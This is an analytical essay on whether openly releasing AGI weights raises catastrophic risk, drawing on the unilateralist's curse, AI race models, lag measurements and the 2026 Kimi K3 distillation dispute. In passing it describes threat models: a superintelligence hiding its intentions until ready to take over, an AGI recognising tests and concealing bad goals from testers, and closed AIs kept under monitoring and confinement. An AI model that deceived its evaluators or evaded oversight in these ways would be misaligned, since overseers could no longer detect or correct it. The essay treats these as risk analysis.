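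### The unilateralist's curse

The danger does not require anyone as careless as Dr. Amoral. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that people who all want what is best for everyone will still take harmful actions too often if each of them can act alone. Suppose that launching a certain AGI would be a disaster, and that each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them launches it is:

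**1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

| Number of developers | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

The developers' judgements may be right on average, but the most optimistic developer decides what happens. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one of their examples, the true value of an action is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50%.

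With open AI, the unilateralist's curse can apply first to the decision to publish a system and then to the decision to run it. If ten companies had the same dangerous AGI, one of them could publish it and undo the restraint of the other nine. Everyone who downloaded it could then separately misjudge whether to run it. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example from the 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

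### How well the formula fits AGI

The formula assumes developers make mistakes independently. Real developers share tests, training methods and sometimes code, so they often miss the same things. Suppose the danger is obvious in nine cases out of ten, and each developer then has a 1% chance of missing it. In the tenth case it is subtle, and each has a 41% chance of missing it. Each developer's average chance of missing the danger is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of ten developers launches falls from 40% to 19%. For fifty developers it falls from 92% to 46%.

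Openness can make mistakes less independent, because developers who build on the same published code inherit the same hidden flaws. It can also make mistakes rarer, if someone finds a flaw and warns the others. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information as a first defence against the curse, but they point out that sharing may be the action in dispute, as it is when developers are deciding whether an AGI is safe to publish. Those developers could instead let a few outsiders inspect it privately, as the forum commenter proposed.

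Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine each have a 1% chance of error and the tenth has a 30% chance, the probability of a wrongful launch is 36%. Halving the error rate of all nine careful developers lowers this only to 33%, while halving the careless one's rate lowers it to 22%. This supports Alexander's focus on the most careless person, as long as that person can build or obtain an AGI and launch it.

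Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder when people can undo the action, though they may notice the harm too late. A developer cannot take back published weights, so publishing them is more like the introduction of rabbits to Australia, one of the paper's historical examples. The landowner Thomas Austin brought over a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do "little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of land.

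The formula also assumes that developers don't reason about each other's decisions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that a person's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction is evidence against acting. In the post's example, 15 people each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and their judgements are 75% accurate. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful paper has a 99% chance of being published. If they reason strategically, each person who favours publication goes ahead only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then has a 43% chance of being published, but a good one has an 18% chance of going unpublished. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

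Individual caution is therefore a poor substitute for a joint decision. The strategic reasoning also requires each developer to know roughly how many others there are and to trust them to reason the same way, and an amoral developer would not attempt it.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their call for conformity. That history is a good reason not to apply the curse to every controversial action, but it is less reassuring about AGI, because nobody would have survived to record a unilateral action that ended humanity. The formula also covers only harmful launches. If an AGI were safe, having many developers would make it more likely that somebody launched it and people got the benefits.

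### Who the developers are

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, made the first attempt to count AGI projects and describe their attitudes to safety. His 2017 paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 45 projects in 30 countries. According to GCRI, he searched the web, earlier technical surveys, and years of papers from the field's journal and conferences. He then used each project's published statements to classify it on points such as whether it shared code and worked on safety.

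In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the earlier survey with a wider search that included a company database and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. They also reclassified the original 45 projects by their new rules, so the figures in the table are comparable.

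| | Projects in the 2017 survey | Projects in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 45 | 72 |
| Some AGI code open to anyone | 25 (56%) | 33 (46%) |
| Code available on request | 3 | 5 |
| Dedicated work on safety | 13 (29%) | 18 (25%) |
| Safety acknowledged, but no dedicated work | 4 | 12 |
| Safety concerns dismissed | 2 | 4 |
| No position on safety found | 26 | 38 |

The share of projects with open code fell because the search was wider. When Fitzgerald and colleagues added the projects that Baum had missed, they counted 70 projects active in 2017, of which 32 (46%) had open code. In 2020 they found dedicated safety work at only 18 projects, open or not, so at least 15 of the 33 open projects had none that they could find. A project might work on safety without publishing anything about it.

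These surveys fit Alexander's picture of many developers, most of whom pay little visible attention to safety. But the surveys are badly out of date. Fitzgerald and colleagues collected most of their data between June and September 2020. They left out work on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless a project explicitly aimed at AGI. Their list includes OpenAI and DeepMind, but not Anthropic or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which now make some of the best open-weight models. It also counts DeepMind as one project, the same as a five-person team, and 30 of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer.

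Six projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, so Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that a similar number were invisible in 2020. Developers who wanted to allow for the curse could not have known exactly how many others there were.

### Computing power as a barrier

Small projects matter less if building AGI takes a huge amount of computing power. Alexander revised his argument for this reason in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He wrote that he and other early critics of OpenAI had not known how important computing power, training and scale were. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with an open model could therefore become a frontier developer. He found that prospect scarier than the present situation, in which people who have a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it".

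Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released in January 2026. One graphics processor performing 400 trillion useful operations per second would take about 460 years to do this. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is more than 80 times higher. Few of the teams in the 2020 survey could have paid for either training run.

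This greatly reduces the number of developers who could be the first to build an AGI by training a giant network. But it doesn't limit the number who could use that AGI after its developer published the weights, because users would need only the hardware to run it, which costs far less than training.

Alexander's remark that people cannot improve on open weights is also too strong. Z.AI got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 through fine-tuning alone. Z.AI is a large developer, and a hobbyist might not manage the same, but any other company with similar resources could start from the same published weights.

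The revision applies only if AGI comes from large-scale training. Goertzel expects it to come from a different architecture, such as his own Hyperon. If a small team discovered a design that reached AGI on modest hardware and published the code, Alexander's original objection would apply almost unchanged.

### How far open models trail

If open models stay behind closed ones, careless developers can only download what more careful developers have had for some time. Epoch AI measures the delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

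For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and tested them in simulated computer networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attack. AISI has more confidence in the short-task result because it used few simulated networks. Those networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

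The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one. The lag was about twice as long on benchmarks whose questions are private. The writers suspect that some open developers train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not, which makes those models look better than they are.

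| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability, earlier analysis | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall capability, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The measurements differ on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed, while the LessWrong analysis found that the overall lag had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Both could be right, since open models may be catching up faster in hacking than in other areas. On the private benchmarks, testers often ran open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty set-ups at those companies may have lowered the models' scores.

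Alexander puts the lag at about six months, which fairly summarizes the recent figures, but his claim that it has held for several years is less accurate. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### Whether the lag leaves time to prepare

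Alexander argues that if closed AIs are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue the goals people intend, but an open one is dangerous, the closed AIs will have six months to warn people and plan a defence. He expects the defenders to keep the advantage even after that. If closed AIs are not aligned either, he thinks open developers are not ruining a safe situation, because the big companies never had the problem under control.

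The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A catastrophe caused by the first AGI would come from whichever developer was ahead, and at present that is a closed developer. But a closed AGI might have bad goals and still do little harm because its developer monitors and confines it. A similar AGI released openly six months later would have no such restraints unless each user added them.

The lag is also an uncertain guide to how much time people have. It measures how long open models took to catch up in the past, but defenders need to know when they will match today's best closed models, which nobody can measure in advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI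 warned that its results could not predict this. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model was still well below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was nevertheless better than GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

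Closed developers may have a longer lead than these figures suggest, because they can use a model privately before releasing it. That extra time helps outside defenders only if the developer tells them what is coming.

A few months' lead can help against hacking, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good open model. It is less clear what people would do with six months' warning of a dangerous open AGI. They might improve their defences or persuade its developer not to publish it. But they would have to believe the warning, and Alexander himself thinks the public hates preparing for threats that have not yet arrived.

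He therefore expects governments to restrict open weights only after a first, limited disaster. He thinks this is early enough to prevent catastrophic misuse, but not a takeover by a superintelligence that would hide its intentions until it was ready. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack will probably come first and prompt a ban. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack first.

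The chance of a warning before AI-assisted attacks become far more effective depends on how fast their effectiveness grows and how often people attempt them. As an invented example, suppose effectiveness doubles every four months and someone attempts an attack every five years on average. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years, and there is a 55% chance that nobody attempts an attack in that time, leaving no warning. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent too. If attempts came once a year on average, the chance of no warning would fall to 5%. Even a ban imposed soon after a warning would only stop new releases.

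### Cheaper training and AI that does research

Developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability as researchers find more efficient training methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch's index in March 2023. Less than three years later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about a quarter as many training operations.

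Suppose, for illustration, that training the first AGI costs $10 billion and that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $370 million after three years and about $14 million after six. Many more organisations could then afford it, including careless ones. Publishing the weights would give them the AGI immediately. Publishing only the training methods might save them years of work, though they would still need to pay for the computing power. On these assumptions, keeping an AGI closed would delay careless developers and give others time to prepare, but would not stop them permanently.

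AI that could do research would weaken Alexander's revision more directly, because anyone with its weights could use it to build a better version. Computing power would still limit how many copies they could run and what experiments those copies could perform. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to overtake a large laboratory, but a careless company or government with a big data centre might become a serious frontier developer.

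Faster research could also leave open models further behind in capability even if the lag in months stayed the same. If a closed developer reached a level of AI that made research five times as fast, and an open model reached the same level four months later, the closed developer would by then have made as much progress as it would previously have made in 20 months. If its AI were aligned, that AI would have a much better chance of defending people against the open model. If not, people could be in serious trouble before the open model was released.

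## How openness affects racing between developers

A developer with a long lead can pause to make its AGI safer and still finish first, but one with rivals close behind may lose the race if it pauses. If openness helps rivals catch up, the first AGI could therefore be more dangerous, even if nobody ever runs a copy of it carelessly.

Bostrom (2017) set out this argument in detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He does not discuss openness about trained weights, which matter so much in 2026.

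### Why a small lead leaves less time for safety

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay near the front. Bostrom argues that the leader then loses two options.

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can pause to finish its safety work. Part of the system for controlling an AI may depend on how that AI works, so developers can finish it only after they have built the rest. Bostrom supposes that this takes six months. A leader that is a year ahead can do the work and still be six months ahead. A leader that is four months ahead, roughly how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in early 2026, would finish two months behind a rival that skipped the work. Having more rivals makes it more likely that one of them will skip it, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

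In a close race, the leader also loses the option of using a safe but weaker AI. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept the slower AI for a while and use the time to find a faster safe method or to negotiate with others.

Openness also helps small teams compete. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI needs three new ideas, and that in a given period a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one, while a group of ten has a 65% chance. If each has to find all three, the researcher succeeds with a probability of 0.1% and the group with about 27%. If other people have already published two of the ideas, the chances rise to 10% and 65%. Publication therefore raises the researcher's chance from less than 1% of the group's to about 15% of it. This applies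 only if developers are held back by a lack of ideas, since a researcher without enough computing power still cannot build the AI.

Openness could also bring AGI sooner and leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open anyway, so more openness would speed it up less than the rest of AI research. But he considers this argument about timing weaker than the one about racing, because a little more openness would probably speed up progress only modestly.

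### Which kinds of openness tighten the race

Bostrom reaches different conclusions about different kinds of openness.

| What a developer shares | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Source code and scientific findings | Rivals catch up, which matters most near the end of the race |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Society can prepare better, but rivals may race harder |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, as long as other sensitive information does not leak out too |
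| Goals, values and governance | Usually good, because rivals who trust each other have less reason to hurry |

Source code and science that a developer publishes long before AGI would probably have spread widely by the final stage of development anyway, so early openness may do little harm. A project could therefore start open and become closed later.

One of the main arguments for openness is that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they believe they will share fully in the benefits of AGI, even when somebody else builds it first. A plan that lets a developer close whenever it likes weakens this argument, because the developer has not made a credible promise to share. Bostrom tentatively concludes that a closer race increases existential risk overall, though he also sees benefits in letting outsiders work on safety.

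### Lead divided by enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled the racing argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chooses 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

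A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to undercut it on safety. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, a safety level of 0.5 would be too high for the leader. The second team could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to it and losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it would cut its precautions.

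If the leader chose 0.2 instead, the second team would have to go below 0.1 to win. Winning would be worth less than 0.1, and losing would be worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The second team no longer gains by competing, so the leader can stop there. In general:

**leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
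| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

The middle row shows Bostrom's worry about openness, as the chance of disaster quadruples when the lead shrinks. The lead is just as small in the last row, but the second team hardly minds losing, so the leader can take every precaution.

Adding teams also makes disaster more likely when every team knows the others' capabilities. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. The risk rises because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams picked at random.

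### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

The rule that safety equals lead divided by enmity holds only when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows even its own. The percentages below come from putting numbers into their formulas for two teams.

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
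|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but developers who can test their own models don't have that option. They can only keep their capabilities private or publish them, which are the last two rows of the table. Publishing lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second, where enmity is greater and capability matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, so Bostrom's later paper oversimplifies when it cites the model as evidence that transparency about capabilities makes races worse.

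Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also find opposing effects. They explain in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum that public knowledge can stop a country from wrongly believing it is behind and rushing to catch up. But a leader that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

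*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an online essay, argues that publishing evaluations of language models and agents built on them significantly reduces risk on balance, even if the results attract more investment to the field. Developers can publish this information without publishing any weights, so arguments for sharing it do not settle whether they should release the models.

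### When sharing might calm a race

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries, but they do not model how sharing would affect the lead. If openness shrinks both enmity and the lead, it could raise or lower the risk. The paper does not state this result, which is inferred from its formula.

Suppose a closed leader has a lead of 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 20%. The leader then publishes its research, and its lead falls to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises to 80% if enmity stays at 0.5, or to 50% if enmity falls to 0.2. To keep the risk at 20%, enmity would have to fall by three quarters, as the lead did, to 0.125.

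Publication alone seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much. Rivals can use published code immediately, but trust takes longer to build and depends on whether they expect the winner to share AGI itself. A legally binding agreement to share the profits might reduce enmity more while giving away less of the lead.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar bargain. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue one type of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Both countries can have reasons to keep the bargain without enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between them is within a certain range. A leader that has already published all its discoveries has none left to offer in exchange.

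A separate model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also suggests caution about helping rivals catch up. In this model, when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### What the racing model leaves out

The percentages in these examples are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a four-month lead into a number on this scale or how to measure one company's enmity towards another.

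The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested that developers might need some kinds of safety to make an AI work well in the real world. For example, an AI agent that deletes its users' files is unsafe and also hard to sell. The commenter also proposed adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. A regulator that required every team to take the same precautions could stop teams from skipping them to get ahead.

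Other simplifications matter more for openness. Teams in the model have independent capabilities, whereas developers who use the same published code improve together. The race also ends when one team wins. But if that team published its AGI, other people could run altered copies with fewer precautions, so the winner's safety level would no longer determine the chance of disaster. The model omits the possibility that a small accident frightens everyone into being more careful.

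### OpenAI's retreat from openness

The founders of OpenAI promised in 2015 to share whatever it developed. According to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the company's early years, OpenAI's main strategy was to hire top researchers, have them do cutting-edge work on AI capabilities, and publish the results.

The essay makes two complaints about OpenAI's effect on racing. The first is that DeepMind had a comfortable lead, and could have taken its time if it thought it was about to do something dangerous, until OpenAI became a credible close competitor. The second is that OpenAI helped others compete by publishing its results, and some of them might care less about safety. Only the second complaint is about openness, because OpenAI would still have cut into DeepMind's lead if it had kept all its research secret.

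OpenAI gradually stopped publishing its most important work. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. In 2023 it released GPT-4 as a closed model and did not disclose its size or training methods, citing both competition and safety. The same year, Anthropic said it rarely published research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

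OpenAI still publishes the weights of some models, such as gpt-oss. A spokesperson told Axios that the company sees open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). OpenAI has not explained how such a framework would work.

OpenAI started open and became closed later, as Bostrom had suggested a project might. This also supports his warning that a promise of openness is not credible if the developer can drop it. The race continued after this change, and OpenAI's strongest competitors now include Anthropic and Google, which also keep their best models closed.

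### Kimi K3 and distillation

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The Wire China reports that within a day it displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, the first Chinese model to do so. The Insider reports in Russian (*Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*) that K3 outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 cost several times less to use than its American competitors, and Moonshot promised to publish the full weights on 27 July. British and American government testers found that K3 was much further behind in hacking.

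On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to build K3. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 using a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He did not present evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

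Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, as saying sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. These dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained the whole of K3 on Fable 5's answers, but it could still have used those answers in a late round of fine-tuning, or distilled older Claude models. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

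Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 also called itself Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. This suggests that its training data included text written by Claude. But people have posted a great deal of such text online, so the finding does not show that Moonshot collected it deliberately, or that any of it came from Fable 5.

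Moonshot said that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. In November an unnamed source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot down, and that it had started distilling from Google and Meta models instead (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). If the source is right, distillation helps Moonshot, but how much it contributed to K3 is still unclear.

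Distillation narrows the difference between open and closed models. A closed developer keeps its weights but sells its model's answers, and rivals can train their own models on those answers. Amodei argued in a July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring China's best models within a few months of America's, but not level with them.

Closed developers can still make distillation harder. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, and a source told Reuters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has no such defence, because anyone with a copy can generate as many answers as their hardware allows. Keeping a model closed therefore protects a lead somewhat, though less than keeping it secret would.

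### How Washington and Beijing responded

American officials treated K3 as a threat. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the administration had not yet worked out detailed safety standards for either.

Several AI experts called the accusations political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. According to Axios, supporters of open models feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on models that had nothing to do with distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warned that closed laboratories could benefit from rules that made it harder for competitors to release models.

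On 19 November the United States began to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for arrangements that provide more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and a source told Reuters that the company expected this gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. This fits Bostrom's prediction that computing power matters more when developers have access to the same algorithms. A government can restrict access to chips to widen a lead that open publication has narrowed.

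Beijing has not settled on a policy on open models. On 8 July, before K3 came out, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed possible limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also used the speech to call for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

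In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would cover the weights of some models with at least two trillion parameters, a group that includes K3. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the draft offers simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, but does not think it is doing so now.

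The reaction to K3 counts against the idea that sharing reduces enmity, since the main American responses were accusations and tighter controls. But it is not a clean test, because the officials objected to alleged copying and to Moonshot's alleged use of restricted chips. They might have reacted differently to an open model without those suspicions. Moonshot was also behind the leading developers, and a leader that shared its own best work would be making a much more generous offer.

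### Races between closed developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when developers' capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its capability lead over the second-place developer. Suppose two closed developers have capabilities of 1 and 0.9, an open developer has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5.

| Situation | Gap between first and second | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 0.1 | 80% |
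| The open developer leaves | 0.1 | 80% |
| The second closed developer leaves | 0.4 | 20% |
| The leader publishes everything and the others catch up | 0 | 100% |

With these invented numbers, stopping the open developer makes no difference to the leader, but removing the leader's closed rival makes an enormous difference. Openness is disastrous only when the leader practises it. This resembles the situation in July 2026, when Moonshot's K3 trailed the best models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so those two companies had more reason to worry about each other than about Moonshot.

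The model understates the effect of open releases in two ways. Other developers can build on an open model, and one of them might eventually take second place. A cheap open model can take customers from the leaders and pressure them to release new products sooner. It is unclear whether K3 made any closed laboratory cut its testing.

Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He says it is irrelevant whether the government releases the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret.

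In the model, somebody with this fear has high enmity. Even with a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 56% at an enmity of 0.9, compared with 20% at an enmity of 0.5. Amodei wants to widen America's lead by restricting chips and distillation. A wider lead would give American developers more time for safety, but they would have to choose to use it that way, and they also compete with each other.

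A closed laboratory that calls for everyone to slow down is proposing that it and its rivals agree to stop racing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend such agreements for especially dangerous races, because a team that slows down alone may lose. A laboratory can therefore sincerely want a slowdown and still keep racing until the others agree. It may also have a selfish reason to propose one, since a pause would preserve its lead and keep cheaper competitors off the market.

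Open release makes an agreement to limit racing harder to reach and enforce, because a company that has downloaded a strong model can keep improving it without joining. But even if every open developer stopped, the leading closed laboratories would still need an agreement with each other.

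## How openness might lower the risk

Supporters of openness, including technology companies with something to sell, argue that it can make AGI safer. They say that outsiders can inspect a published system for faults, use it for safety research and run it to defend themselves, and that no small group can keep it for itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists wider distribution of power, fewer single points of failure and easier safety research as advantages of open weights, but warns that some open models might enable serious misuse even with safeguards. Whether openness reduces existential risk depends on how well these benefits would carry over to an AGI, and on whether people could get them without the weights being published.

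### Many people looking for errors

The Singularity Institute cited Bill Hibbard's views on oversight when it announced OpenCog in 2008. His paper *Open Source AI*, from about the same time, starts from the idea that experts often act as agents for other people, as politicians do for voters and executives do for a company's owners. Agents may be tempted to serve themselves, and transparency protects against this by letting people see what their agents do. Hibbard thinks the designers of superhuman AI represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because what they build will affect everyone. He wants law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents, and argues that preventing corruption would then require an open source design.

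An AI developer can be transparent without letting everyone run its AI. It could publish its goals, decisions and test results, and show the design to public auditors. Similarly, shareholders can check a company's accounts without receiving a copy of its machines.

Hibbard also argues that openness would help people catch errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. When the AI researcher Shane Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard answers that a physical machine has to hold those intentions, so nobody can prove they will last without proving things about the physical world. Without a guarantee, he thinks the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design. He would also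 want any proof published, because proposed proofs often contain errors.

This works well for code that people write by hand. Suppose a line in a robot's program makes it stop when a person is *more* than a metre away, but the programmer meant *less*. Anyone who reads the line can see the mistake and fix it by changing one symbol.

A model's weights are different because they are numbers, with no readable instructions among them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years, and the reader would find no line about people or distances. Training spreads each behaviour over many numbers, and each number can affect many behaviours, so a reader can't identify a single number as the cause of a fault.

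Researchers can still learn something from the weights by recording the network's internal activity while it answers a question, changing part of that activity and seeing what happens. But most outsiders look for faults by running the model, and having more people helps with that too. If a fault appears in one answer in a million, a hundred testers who each try a thousand prompts have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and a thousand testers have about a 63% chance. More testers would help much less with an AGI that recognised tests and hid its bad goals until it was strong, because it would behave well for all of them.

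In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation says people can fix the flaws in open models because they can see them. But fixing a model usually requires more training, which may change other behaviour as well, whereas a volunteer can correct a few lines of hand-written software and others can check the correction. Cybernews also notes that open-weight developers usually keep their training data and code private, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace a fault to its cause. Tse and colleagues add that when many developers build on the same few open models, one unresolved flaw can make all their products fail together.

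Hibbard's argument therefore fits OpenCog better than it fits a language model, since OpenCog had explicit goals and hand-written components that people could read. But OpenCog would also have formed its own beliefs through experience, and people could not have checked those beliefs in advance by reading the original code.

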